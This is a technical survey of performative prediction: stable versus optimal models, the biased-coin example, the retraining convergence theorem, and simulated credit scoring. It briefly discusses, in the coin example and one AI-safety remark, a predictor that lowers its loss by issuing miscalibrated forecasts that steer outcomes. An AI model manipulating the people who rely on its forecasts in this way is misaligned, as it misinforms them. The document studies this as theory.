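# Performative Stability and Performative Optimality in Machine Learning

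## How a deployed model changes the data it is judged on

Performative prediction is the area of machine learning theory that studies models whose use changes the data they are later judged on. A lender's risk score is the usual example. The lender trains a model on its past loans, uses it to estimate how likely each new applicant is to default, and charges higher interest rates to applicants who look risky. Higher rates mean larger payments, which make default more likely. The score therefore helps bring about part of what it predicts, and this effect is included in the repayment data the lender uses to check its forecasts a year or two later.

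A deployed model does change the data it is judged on, but the effect can be small. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which a large Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 holders of one credit card to annual rates of 15, 25, 35 or 45 percent for 26 months. About 19 percent of borrowers defaulted during the trial. Cutting the rate from 45 to 15 percent lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, while regulators at Mexico's central bank had predicted an average drop of 8.6 points. The cut had no effect among the newest borrowers. Losing a job raised default by 7.6 points over eighteen months, about seven times the effect of the rate change over the same period. A lender in this position has some influence on its own data, but most of what makes people default is outside its control.

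A risk score can affect the data through more than the price of a loan. In the simulated lending market of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), safer borrowers are more sensitive to cost, so higher rates drive them away and leave a riskier pool, even though the chance of default at a given risk score stays the same. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) models a bank whose loan itself changes the odds of repayment. The money may cover a temporary shortfall, or it may add to a debt that was already too large. Applicants may also rearrange their finances to suit the model. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) consider this harder to fix than the effect of price. A lender can treat the interest rate as another input and predict default at each rate, but applicants who change their payment patterns because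 of the model break the correlations it learned from older records.

A model's predictions can lead people to act in ways that make them more accurate or less accurate. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, contrasts video recommendations, which tend to fulfil themselves because people click on what the platform ranks highly, with traffic forecasts, which tend to defeat themselves because drivers crowd onto the road that was forecast to be clear. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself. For decades, machine learning theory left out this effect and treated the source of the data as fixed.

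### The distribution map and the two definitions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first version 2020) supplied the missing formalism. In ordinary supervised learning, the learner (whoever trains and deploys the model) looks for the parameters θ with the lowest expected loss on a single data distribution. The parameters are the numbers that define the model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty that model θ incurs on a data point z, which usually consists of features x and an outcome y.

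Perdomo and colleagues replaced the single distribution with a function called the distribution map. For each model θ, it gives D(θ), the distribution of data that arises once the learner has deployed θ. For the lender, D(θ) describes who applies when θ sets the rates, what features they have, and who defaults. The learner normally does not know this function and can only deploy a model and collect the data that follow.

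The natural score for a model is then its performative risk, the expected loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ).

The difficulty is that θ now appears in two places, in the loss and in the distribution. The decoupled risk separates them:

DPR(θ, φ) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], with z from D(θ).

Here θ is the model in use, and φ is any model that the learner scores on the resulting data without deploying it. When φ and θ are the same model, the decoupled risk is just the performative risk. With this notation the two senses in which a model can be good fit side by side:

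| | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Performatively stable, θ_PS | θ_PS = arg min over φ of DPR(θ_PS, φ) | No model fits the data that θ_PS brings about better than θ_PS does |
| Performatively optimal, θ_PO | θ_PO = arg min over θ of DPR(θ, θ) | No other model would have had a lower loss once deployed |

To test for stability, the learner evaluates every alternative model on the data that the deployed model caused. To test for optimality, it evaluates each alternative on the data that alternative would have caused if deployed. A lender with a stable credit-scoring model can refit it to the latest defaults and get the same model back. A lender with an optimal model could not have done better with any other, given how borrowers would have responded to that other model.

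An optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk, so its risk is never higher than a stable model's. If the population does not respond to the model, D(θ) is the same for every θ, and both definitions reduce to minimizing risk on a fixed distribution, as in ordinary supervised learning. Otherwise, neither property implies the other.

A learner can check whether a model is stable with data it already has, by fitting a new model to current conditions and seeing whether it outperforms the one in use. No such check exists for optimality, because current data generally do not show how another model would have performed after people had responded to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model brings about contain no evidence against it, even though a better model may exist.

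All of this assumes that the distribution map has no memory. Perdomo and colleagues require that the same model, deployed at two different times, bring about the same distribution, whatever the learner deployed before. Lending may not satisfy this requirement, because a household that last year's interest rate pushed into default still has the default on its record when this year's model is deployed. The basic framework also describes only the state after everyone has adjusted. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while loan applicants may take years to learn how best to respond to a new model. They discuss a variant with memory, due to Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, in which the next distribution depends on both the deployed model and the current distribution.

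The basic framework makes two further idealizations. The map takes the model's exact parameters as its input, although a real applicant usually sees only a decision or a score. The framework also assumes that only the deployed model changes the data, so it leaves out outside events such as a recession.

### How strongly the population responds

Very little follows from the definitions without some limit on how abruptly the data can change in response to the model. Perdomo and colleagues set this limit using the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance (W₁). If each distribution is thought of as a pile of earth, the distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. If every applicant's reported income rises by $100, the distribution has moved a distance of 100. If only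 one applicant in ten reports $100 more, it has moved 10.

Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move in this sense per unit of change in the model. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖,

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. For example, if applicants respond to a linear credit score by shifting their features from x to x − εθ, then a change of one unit in θ shifts every applicant by ε.

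The condition rules out sudden jumps, and real populations may not satisfy it. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that jumps are common wherever institutions act on cut-offs. They point to public schools in Wisconsin, where the likelihood of graduation jumps at the predicted score below which a student qualifies for help. But a jump in outcomes at the cut-off doesn't necessarily make the distribution map jump. In the bank model of *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, everyone with a score above a threshold gets a loan, and moving the threshold changes the outcomes only of applicants whose scores lie between the old value and the new one. If a loan changes the chance of repayment by λ and the density of scores is nowhere above B, the data distribution shifts by at most λB per unit change in the threshold. (The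 paper measures the shift by total variation, roughly the share of probability that moves, but with a yes-or-no outcome the same bound holds for the earth mover's distance.) So the condition can hold despite a cut-off when scores are well spread out, but it fails when many people share the same score, or when a single forecast covers everybody and they all switch at once.

Two more constants describe the loss. Strong convexity, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move. A loss is γ-strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangents by at least a parabola of that steepness:

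ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient, the slope of the loss in the parameters. The squared error (z − θ)² of a single forecast θ has γ = 2, while a straight-line loss such as zθ has γ = 0.

Smoothness, β, is how fast that slope can change when either the parameters or the data change:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ and ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

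For the squared error, the slope is 2(θ − z), so β = 2. The absolute error |z − θ| is not β-smooth for any β, because its slope jumps from −1 to +1 when the forecast θ passes the outcome z.

The three constants combine into ρ = εβ/γ, which measures the strength of the population's response relative to the curvature of the loss. If the learner changes the deployed model by one unit, the data move by at most ε, and the model that best fits the data moves by at most ρ. So when ρ is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before, and the process converges.

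Strategic classification is a special case of the framework in which people spend money or effort to change their features and get a better prediction, but their outcomes stay the same. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) introduced another special case, outcome performativity, in which a prediction changes a person's outcome but not their features, as when a school gives extra help to a pupil whom its model rates as unlikely to graduate.

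Kim and Perdomo also point out that the optimal model depends heavily on the choice of loss. If y = 1 means that a pupil graduates, the loss 1 − y does not include the forecast, and the optimal model is whichever one leads the most pupils to graduate. Even with squared error, which is meant to reward only accuracy, the optimal model in the field's standard example makes forecasts that do not come true at the stated rate.

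### The biased coin

The example comes from Perdomo and colleagues. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The learner sees X and forecasts the chance that a coin lands heads (Y = 1), using a model with a single parameter:

forecast = ½ + θX.

The coin has a bias μ of its own, and it also leans toward whatever the learner forecasts, with strength ε:

P(Y = 1 | X) = ½ + μX + εθX.

The loss is the squared error, (Y − ½ − θX)². This is outcome performativity, because the forecast affects the toss but not X. The ε in the formula equals the map's sensitivity, and β and γ are both 2, so ρ = ε.

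To find the performative risk, group the loss as ((Y − ½) − θX)² and multiply out:

(Y − ½)² − 2θX(Y − ½) + θ²X².

Since Y is 0 or 1, the first term is always ¼. Since X² is always 1, the last term is θ². For the middle term, the average of Y − ½ given X is μX + εθX. Multiplying by X gives μ + εθ, so the term averages −2θ(μ + εθ). Together:

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2θ(μ + εθ) + θ² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

This is a parabola in θ. It opens upward, because the example keeps ε below ½ − μ so that the chance of heads stays between 0 and 1. Setting the slope −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ to zero gives the optimal model:

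θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε).

For the stable model, hold the deployed θ fixed, so that the coin no longer moves, and ask which φ fits the tosses best. The same expansion gives

DPR(θ, φ) = ¼ − 2(μ + εθ)φ + φ²,

which is lowest at φ = μ + εθ. A stable model is its own best fit, so θ = μ + εθ, and therefore

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε).

The gap between 1 − ε and 1 − 2ε comes entirely from the learner's influence on the coin. The optimal model minimizes the loss when the coin shifts with θ, whereas the stable model minimizes it with the coin held fixed.

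With μ = ε = 0.2, a learner that first fits a model to tosses no forecast has influenced gets θ = 0.2. Deploying that model changes the coin's bias, and refitting after each deployment gives 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, approaching the stable value of 0.25. The optimal value is one third. At X = +1, the three models compare as follows.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Actual rate of heads | Performative risk |
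|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any deployment | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecast is exactly right. The optimal model's forecast is off by almost seven points, and yet its average loss is about 2 percent lower. (At X = −1 everything is mirrored: the stable model forecasts 25 percent and heads come up 25 percent of the time, while the optimal model forecasts 16.7 percent and heads come up 23.3 percent of the time.)

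How can a wrong forecast have the lower loss? Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, split the performative risk in a way that answers this:

PR(θ) = [PR(θ) − min over φ of DPR(θ, φ)] + min over φ of DPR(θ, φ).

The bracketed term is the misfit, the amount by which θ falls short of the best model for its own data. The last term is the loss that would remain even with the best model, and it measures how hard those data are to predict. For the coin, the misfit is the squared gap between the forecast and the actual rate p, and the remaining loss is p(1 − p). The stable model has no misfit and a remaining loss of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The optimal model has a misfit of 0.0044 and a remaining loss of 0.1789. Its remaining loss is lower because a coin that lands heads 76.7 percent of the time is easier to predict than one that lands heads 75 percent of the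 time. The learner makes the coin more predictable by overstating its forecast, which adds 0.0044 in misfit but lowers the remaining loss by 0.0086.

Near the stable model, the misfit grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the coin becomes more predictable in direct proportion to it. Raising θ from 0.25 to 0.26, for example, adds about 0.00006 in misfit and removes about 0.001 from the remainder. A learner at the stable model can lower its loss by exaggerating slightly whenever the coin has some bias of its own and responds to the forecast at all.

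Retraining would not preserve the optimal model either. If a learner deployed it and then fitted a new model to the resulting tosses, θ = 0.267 would fit better, with a loss of 0.1789 on those tosses. But deploying the new model would move the coin back toward fair and raise the loss to 0.1860, which is worse than the optimal model's 0.1833.

If the coin's bias shifts away from the forecast, the optimal model understates the bias instead of overstating it. With μ = 0.2 and ε = −0.2, the stable model gives heads a 66.7 percent chance at X = +1, which matches the actual frequency. The optimal model gives heads a 64.3 percent chance, but heads come up 67.1 percent of the time. Forecasts further from 50 percent now make the coin fairer and therefore harder to predict, so the learner lowers its loss by forecasting closer to 50 percent.

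At X = +1, the stable model raises the coin's chance of heads from 70 percent, its value before any forecast, to 75 percent. The factor 1/(1 − ε) is the sum 1 + ε + ε² + …, because each round of retraining picks up the effect of the round before. Hardt finds the same factor in a much broader setting, where the average outcome is a fixed signal plus some multiple of the prediction. In Hardt's example, the signal is the quality of a video and the outcome is how long people watch it, which also depends on how prominently the platform displays it. A stable prediction of watch time is accurate, but it includes the effect of the platform's own promotion.

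Researchers disagree about which of these models a learner should want. Some favour the stable model because retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Others favour the optimal model because the learner bears the loss that occurs after deployment. A third group cares first about calibrated predictions, and objects that a forecast of 83.3 percent for something that happens 76.7 percent of the time misinforms everyone who relies on it. In AI safety, the argument for stability is that a predictor has no incentive to manipulate the people who listen to it if it only fits its forecasts to the world and never steers the world to match them.

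## The case for stability as the end point of retraining

Supporters of stable models point out that when a deployed model becomes less accurate because the data have changed, companies usually retrain it on recent data and deploy the result. They do this whatever caused the change, and often regard it as a nuisance. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the models themselves often cause the change. They went through a published table of applications in which data drift over time and marked those where predictions would naturally produce the drift. For example, fraudsters rewrite their emails to get past the current filter. Police patrol the places that a model flagged, which deters crime there. Customers buy and rate what a recommender showed them.

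In all these cases a retrained model changes the data again, so retraining could go on forever. It can stop once the learner reaches a stable model, so Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as a process that moves toward an equilibrium. Farina and Perdomo similarly say that stability rules out a runaway loop in which the learner keeps replacing models that no longer fit the data they brought about. Stopping also saves money and trouble. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that people have to adapt to every new model and that replacing a model in a large production system is technically hard.

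Retraining also needs only data collected under the current model, and the learner can use the same data to measure how far that model is from being stable. Farina and Perdomo use the gap between the model's loss on these data and the lowest loss that any model achieves on them. In the coin example, a learner that deploys θ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.1940 on the resulting tosses, while the best fit to those tosses, θ = 0.24, has a loss of 0.1924. The gap is 0.0016, so the learner should still retrain.

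This case for stability depends on retraining reaching a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does when the population responds weakly enough, and added that the stable model's loss is then close to the lowest attainable.

### The retraining theorem

Repeated risk minimization is an idealized form of retraining. The learner deploys a model θₜ, observes the whole distribution D(θₜ) instead of a sample from it, and deploys the exact best fit as the next model:

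θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θ) = arg min over φ of DPR(θ, φ).

A model is stable if G leaves it unchanged. For the coin, G(θ) = μ + εθ, and the successive models 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496 are 0.05, 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0004 away from the stable value, 0.25. Each round multiplies the distance by ρ = 0.2. The theorem extends this convergence to every problem that satisfies the conditions on ε, β and γ.

The proof bounds the distance between the best fits, a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′), for any two models θ and θ′. Let f(φ) = DPR(θ, φ) be the loss of a model φ on the data from θ, and let g(φ) = DPR(θ′, φ) be its loss on the data from θ′. Then a minimizes f, and b minimizes g.

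Strong convexity comes in first. The loss is γ-strongly convex at each data point, so its average f is γ-strongly convex too. Applying the definition once at b and once at a gives

f(a) ≥ f(b) + ∇f(b)·(a − b) + (γ/2)‖a − b‖²

f(b) ≥ f(a) + (γ/2)‖a − b‖².

The second line has no slope term because a is the lowest point of f. Adding the two lines and cancelling f(a) and f(b) leaves

∇f(b)·(b − a) ≥ γ‖a − b‖².

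So if b is far from the lowest point of f, then f must be steep at b.

The population's response limits how steep it can be. Since b is the lowest point of g, the slope of g is zero there, and any slope that f has at b must come from the difference between the two sets of data. By smoothness, moving one data point by a distance of 1 changes the slope by at most β. Moving a whole distribution by an earth mover's distance of W therefore changes the average slope by at most βW. By the definition of sensitivity, D(θ) and D(θ′) are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, so

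‖∇f(b)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖.

(If b lies at the edge of the permitted range of parameters, the slope of g there may not be zero, but it then has the right sign for the argument to go through.)

The product ∇f(b)·(b − a) can be no larger than the length of ∇f(b) times the length of b − a. Putting the two results together gives γ‖a − b‖² ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖‖a − b‖, and dividing both sides by γ‖a − b‖ gives

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = εβ/γ.

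The population responds differently to two different models, which can make the refitted models differ too, but strong convexity limits that difference. If ρ is below 1, the limit is tight enough that retraining brings any two models closer together.

The rest follows from the Banach fixed-point theorem, a standard result about maps that shrink all distances by at least a fixed factor. Each change of model is at most ρ times the size of the one before, so all the changes together add up to a finite distance and the models approach a limit. G leaves the limit unchanged, which makes it a stable model. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. And since each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ,

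‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

The distance falls to a thousandth of its initial value within 5 rounds if ρ is 0.2, 10 rounds if it is 0.5, 66 if it is 0.9 and 688 if it is 0.99. If ρ is known, the latest change of model also gives a bound on the remaining distance, which is at most ρ/(1 − ρ) times that change. In the coin example this factor is ¼. The step from 0.24 to 0.248 is 0.008, and the remaining distance is 0.002.

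The bound concerns only the size of the response, so it holds for both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the example of a travel-time forecast, where a longer forecast keeps drivers away and shortens the trip. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather and would take 40 in rain, but each minute the forecast adds to the usual 30 keeps enough drivers at home to save half a minute. Retraining then moves the rainy-day forecast from 40 minutes to 35, 37.5 and 36.25. The forecast alternates above and below 36⅔ minutes, and its distance from that value halves each time.

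Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also note that a learner cannot reduce ρ by changing the units of the model's parameters. If it doubles the parameter values this way, ε and the relevant part of β each fall by half and γ falls to a quarter of its value, so ρ does not change.

### What happens without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues showed that the theorem needs all of its conditions, by dropping one at a time and finding a problem on which retraining fails. The most striking of these problems has a linear loss, which has no curvature at all. The learner picks a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ. On the data from a deployed model θ, any other model φ has the loss

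DPR(θ, φ) = εβθφ.

If θ is positive, this loss is lowest at φ = −1. After the learner deploys −1, the outcome is −ε and the loss of φ becomes −εβφ, which is lowest at φ = 1. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, from any starting point except 0 and however small ε is. The only stable model is θ = 0. It is also the optimal model, because the performative risk is εβθ². This risk is highest at 1 and −1, so retraining alternates between the two worst models available.

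The proof fails here at its first step. A tiny change in the data reverses the slope of the loss, and without curvature the best fit can move all the way to the other end of the range. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the general difficulty by comparing two effects. Refitting lowers the loss on the old data, but deploying the new model changes the data, and the resulting harm can grow with the square of the change in the model. Strong convexity, unlike convexity alone, makes the gain from refitting grow with the square as well.

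Adding a little curvature to the loss makes retraining converge in the linear example. If the learner adds a penalty of (γ/2)θ², the best fit to the data from θ becomes −ρθ. With ρ = 0.5, retraining from θ = 1 gives −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125, and converges to 0.

Retraining can also fail to settle when the loss is not smooth. Perdomo and colleagues constructed a strongly convex loss with a kink, C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², again with y = εθ. If C is large and the learner starts from θ = 2, retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε) (2 and −5 when ε = 0.1). The last condition is that ρ be below 1. For a squared-error forecast of an outcome equal to 1 + εθ, each retraining changes the model by exactly ε times the previous change, so retraining cannot settle once ε reaches 1.

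These examples show that the theorem would be false if any of its conditions were simply dropped. Retraining can still succeed on problems that violate a condition, and in simulations it often does.

Strong convexity is a restrictive requirement because the two most common losses in machine learning lack it. Farina and Perdomo point out that neither the squared error of a linear model nor the logistic loss is strongly convex at every data point. The loss at a single data point depends on only one combination of the parameters, so it is flat in all other directions. Learners usually address this with regularization, which adds a penalty on large parameters. The penalty is ordinarily used to stop a model from fitting the noise in its training data, but here it also makes the loss strongly convex.

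Hardt bases a newer argument for retraining on this second role. In Hardt's model, the outcome is a fixed signal plus feedback from the prediction, and the learner minimizes squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. Each round of retraining then divides the effect of the previous prediction by 1 + δ, so for any strength of feedback, a large enough penalty makes retraining converge.

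The penalty also changes the model that retraining converges to. Adding δθ² to the loss in the coin example gives G(θ) = (μ + εθ)/(1 + δ), whose fixed point is μ/(1 + δ − ε). With δ = 0.2, the fixed point is 0.2 instead of 0.25, so the learner ends up with the same inaccurate model it had before any retraining. This model is stable for the penalized loss but not for the squared error that the learner set out to minimize.

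Hardt also offers a way to recover the original stable model. In the coin example, the change from 0.24 to 0.248 is one fifth of the change from 0.2 to 0.24, so the coin responds with strength 0.2. From this the learner can calculate the stable value, 0.25, and deploy it after refitting only twice. The method works if the signal and the strength of the response stay the same from round to round. Otherwise, the ratio of two successive changes no longer measures the strength of the response.

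### Smaller steps and limited data

Real learners do not find the exact best model for an entire distribution. Perdomo and colleagues therefore also studied repeated gradient descent, in which the learner takes a single downhill step on the current data and then deploys the result:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η E[∇ℓ(z; θₜ)], with z from D(θₜ).

The step size η sets how far the model moves. If a step leads outside the permitted range, the learner goes back to the nearest permitted model. The formula uses the slope of the loss on the current data, not the slope of the performative risk, which would require the learner to know how the data will move.

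They proved that this procedure converges to the stable model under a stricter condition,

ε < γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)), with η at most 2/(β + γ).

Even with tiny steps this means ε < γ/(β + γ), whereas exact retraining needs only ε < γ/β. For a loss with β = γ, the limit on ε drops from 1 to ½. Perdomo and colleagues did not know whether the difference was real or came from their method of proof. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues settled the question later in 2020. They proved that repeated gradient descent converges whenever ε < γ/β, provided that the stable model is not at the edge of the permitted range and that the learner uses the step size

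η = (γ − εβ)/(2(1 + ε²)β²).

In the coin example this is about 0.19, and the learner moves from 0.2 to 0.215, 0.226 and 0.233. Each step covers about 31 percent of the remaining distance, compared with 80 percent for exact retraining.

Small steps can also help where exact retraining fails. In the linear example, a gradient step multiplies θ by 1 − ηεβ, so small steps move θ smoothly to 0, while exact retraining makes it flip back and forth. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found other problems, with convex but not strongly convex losses, on which repeated gradient descent fails for every choice of step sizes.

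A learner also has to work from finite samples. Perdomo and colleagues showed that if ε is below γ/(2β) and the samples are large enough, retraining brings the model within a distance δ of the stable model and keeps it there. Outside that distance, retraining moves the model toward the stable one by more than sampling error can move it away. Within that distance, sampling error can move the model away from the stable one, but not farther than δ.

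The proof requires very large samples because each one must resemble the whole distribution in earth mover's distance. This takes on the order of 1/(εδ)ᵐ data points per round, where m is the number of values in each data point. For ten features and one outcome, with εδ = 0.1, that is about 100 billion data points, ignoring constants. No one improved on this exponential requirement for exact refitting until 2026, when Farina and Perdomo proved a much better bound for a learner that refits to all the data it has collected and then chooses at random among its past models. Progress came sooner for learners that output a single model, through methods that don't try to reconstruct the whole distribution.

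### Deploying after every update or after many

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train large models, processes one data point at a time and takes a small step to reduce the loss on that point. Whether the learner deploys each updated model makes no difference when the data come from a fixed distribution, but it matters under performativity, because only deployment changes the distribution. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared two deployment policies. Under greedy deployment, the learner releases a new model after every update. Under lazy deployment, it makes many updates on data from the same deployed model before releasing a new one. For instance, a navigation company could adjust its public forecast after each trip, or observe traffic for several days first.

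Both policies lead to the stable model when ρ is below 1. For greedy deployment, the expected squared distance after k updates satisfies

E‖θₖ₊₁ − θ_PS‖² ≤ M/((γ − εβ)²k + 8L²).

Here M depends on the starting distance and on how noisy the individual slopes are, and L limits how fast the slopes grow away from the best fit. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/k, as in ordinary learning with a strongly convex loss, except that γ − εβ, or γ(1 − ρ), replaces γ. The population's response therefore reduces the effective curvature. At ρ = 0.9 the effective curvature is a tenth of γ, and because the bound divides by its square, the learner may need about a hundred times as much data as it would if nobody responded.

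Lazy deployment approximates exact retraining. The data distribution doesn't change between releases, so enough updates bring the model close to the best fit for that distribution. The learner increases the number of updates before each release in proportion to kᵅ, where k is the number of releases and α is a constant the learner chooses. The squared distance to the stable point then has two parts. One shrinks roughly as ρ²ᵏ, the rate of exact retraining, and the other, which comes from having limited data, shrinks roughly as 1/kᵅ.

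A larger α means fewer releases. The following table shows how the requirements scale for a squared distance of 1/10,000, leaving out all constants.

| Policy | Releases | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

The constants can matter a lot. With ρ = 0.9, for example, even exact retraining may leave 12 percent of the initial squared distance after ten rounds, so a learner would need many more releases to get close to the stable point.

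The formulas suggest that greedy deployment is better when the population responds weakly, since it then behaves almost like ordinary training. Lazy deployment should be better when ρ is close to 1, because the response does not slow down the updates between releases. It should also recover faster from a bad starting model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this by simulating a learner that estimates the average of a quantity. When the learner publishes the estimate θ, the true average becomes 10 + εθ. The learner starts from 10, and the stable estimate is 10/(1 − ε), which is 12.5 for ε = 0.2 but 100 for ε = 0.9. Greedy deployment did better when the response was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. Schedules with a small α made faster progress at first, while those with a large α came closer to the stable estimate in the long run.

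Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, give the clearest explanation of why methods designed for fixed data can work when each update changes the data. They consider an ordinary learning problem with the data fixed at D(θ_PS), the distribution that the stable model brings about. The learner has no access to these data until it has found the stable model, but the gradient it measures on its current data differs from the gradient on the fixed data by at most εβ‖θ − θ_PS‖. The learner is in effect solving the fixed problem with slightly wrong gradients, and the error shrinks to zero as it approaches the solution.

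When the learner minimizes the loss with no constraint or penalty term, the error in the measured slope is never more than ρ times the size of the correct slope. The error therefore shrinks as the correct slope approaches zero, whereas a constant error would leave the learner permanently off target. The two slopes differ in direction by at most 30 degrees at ρ = 0.5 and by at most about 64 degrees at ρ = 0.9. As long as ρ is below 1, the angle stays under 90 degrees, so a small enough step down the measured slope still reduces the loss on the fixed problem.

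The same reasoning gives a second proof of the retraining theorem, which also applies to other methods. Suppose that an update on fixed data multiplies the distance to the solution by at most q, and that its result moves by at most τ when the data move by an earth mover's distance of 1. Under performativity, each update then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most q + ετ. Exact refitting solves a fixed problem in one update, so q = 0, and it has τ = β/γ, so the bound is again εβ/γ = ρ. For gradient steps, this bound proves convergence only for ρ below ½, and Drusvyatskiy and Xiao use a finer argument to prove it for ρ below 1.

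They obtained guarantees this way for several standard algorithms, including accelerated gradient descent, which builds up momentum from step to step and so tends to accumulate errors. It still works, but their proof requires a weaker response, with ρ below roughly κ^(−1/4), where κ measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. For κ = 10,000, the limit is about 0.1.

They also improved the trade-off between releases and data. With a better schedule, lazy deployment needs a number of releases that grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, and about as much data as greedy deployment, apart from a factor that depends on ρ. When ρ is well below 1, a learner can therefore reach a stable model with few releases and a reasonable amount of data.

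### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated credit market. They used records of 18,357 people from a public data set, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted on a loan. Each record has ten features, and the simulated applicants can manipulate three of them: how much of their available credit they use, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans. The bank predicts default with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. In this strategic classification problem, each applicant shifts the three features from x to x − εθ. The researchers treated the data set as the whole population, so there was no sampling error.

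The bank minimizes the logistic loss plus a penalty of (γ/2)‖θ‖², with γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. Since β is at least 2 in this problem, the theorem cannot guarantee convergence for any ε above 0.027. Of the values that Perdomo and colleagues tried, only ε = 0.01 met the condition. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Repeated gradient descent also converged for small ε and diverged for large ε, but it took longer. It converged even though none of the values met the original condition for this method.

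Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later used the same simulator, with γ/β at about 0.01, to compare greedy and lazy deployment. Greedy deployment did better at ε = 0.001, which is within the guarantee, but lazy deployment did much better at ε = 100 and improved further as α increased. They located the stable model by running exact retraining until it converged, so retraining reached a stable model even at ε = 100, where ρ is about 10,000.

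Part of the explanation is that the theorem relies on worst-case constants. It counts only the curvature present at every data point, which for the logistic loss comes entirely from the penalty. The average loss over all applicants has more curvature, and Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's argument needs only the average. But for features on this scale, the logistic loss can add only about 0.25 to γ, which lowers ρ by less than a factor of ten. The simulated response is also easy for a classifier to handle, because all applicants shift their features by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them that the classifier relies on. Real applicants differ in how much they can manipulate their features and how hard it is for them to do so, and retraining may not work as well with them.

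Convergence is not reliable this far outside the guarantee. On another strategic classification problem, with n = 200 and ε = 5, Drusvyatskiy and Xiao saw exact retraining oscillate wildly. They then tried the proximal point method, which adds a penalty of ‖φ − θₜ‖²/(2η) for moving away from the current model. This method reached the stable model with η between 1 and 5, more slowly for smaller values, but oscillated with η = 10. Unlike a penalty on large parameters, this penalty does not change which models are stable, because it is zero once the model stops moving. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao left open the question of why the method works so far beyond the range of their theorems.

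## The case for minimizing the loss that follows deployment

Retraining can settle on a stable model even when another model would have a lower loss once deployed. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) therefore argue that learners should aim for the optimal model instead. The learner bears the loss that follows deployment, so it should choose a model by anticipating how the population will respond to each one. Miller and colleagues introduced the comparison with an echo chamber because a stable model is only the best model for the data that its own deployment produces.

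Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, similarly object that work on stability neglects the purpose of training a model, which is to get a low loss in use. Suppose, for example, that a shop sells 100 − 2θ units a day at a profit margin of θ dollars per unit. Its loss is minus its daily profit, or −zθ, where z is the number of units sold. At a margin of $10, the shop sells 80 units and earns $800. If it treats those 80 sales as fixed, a higher margin always looks better. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, describe this mistake as raising prices while ignoring the lost sales.

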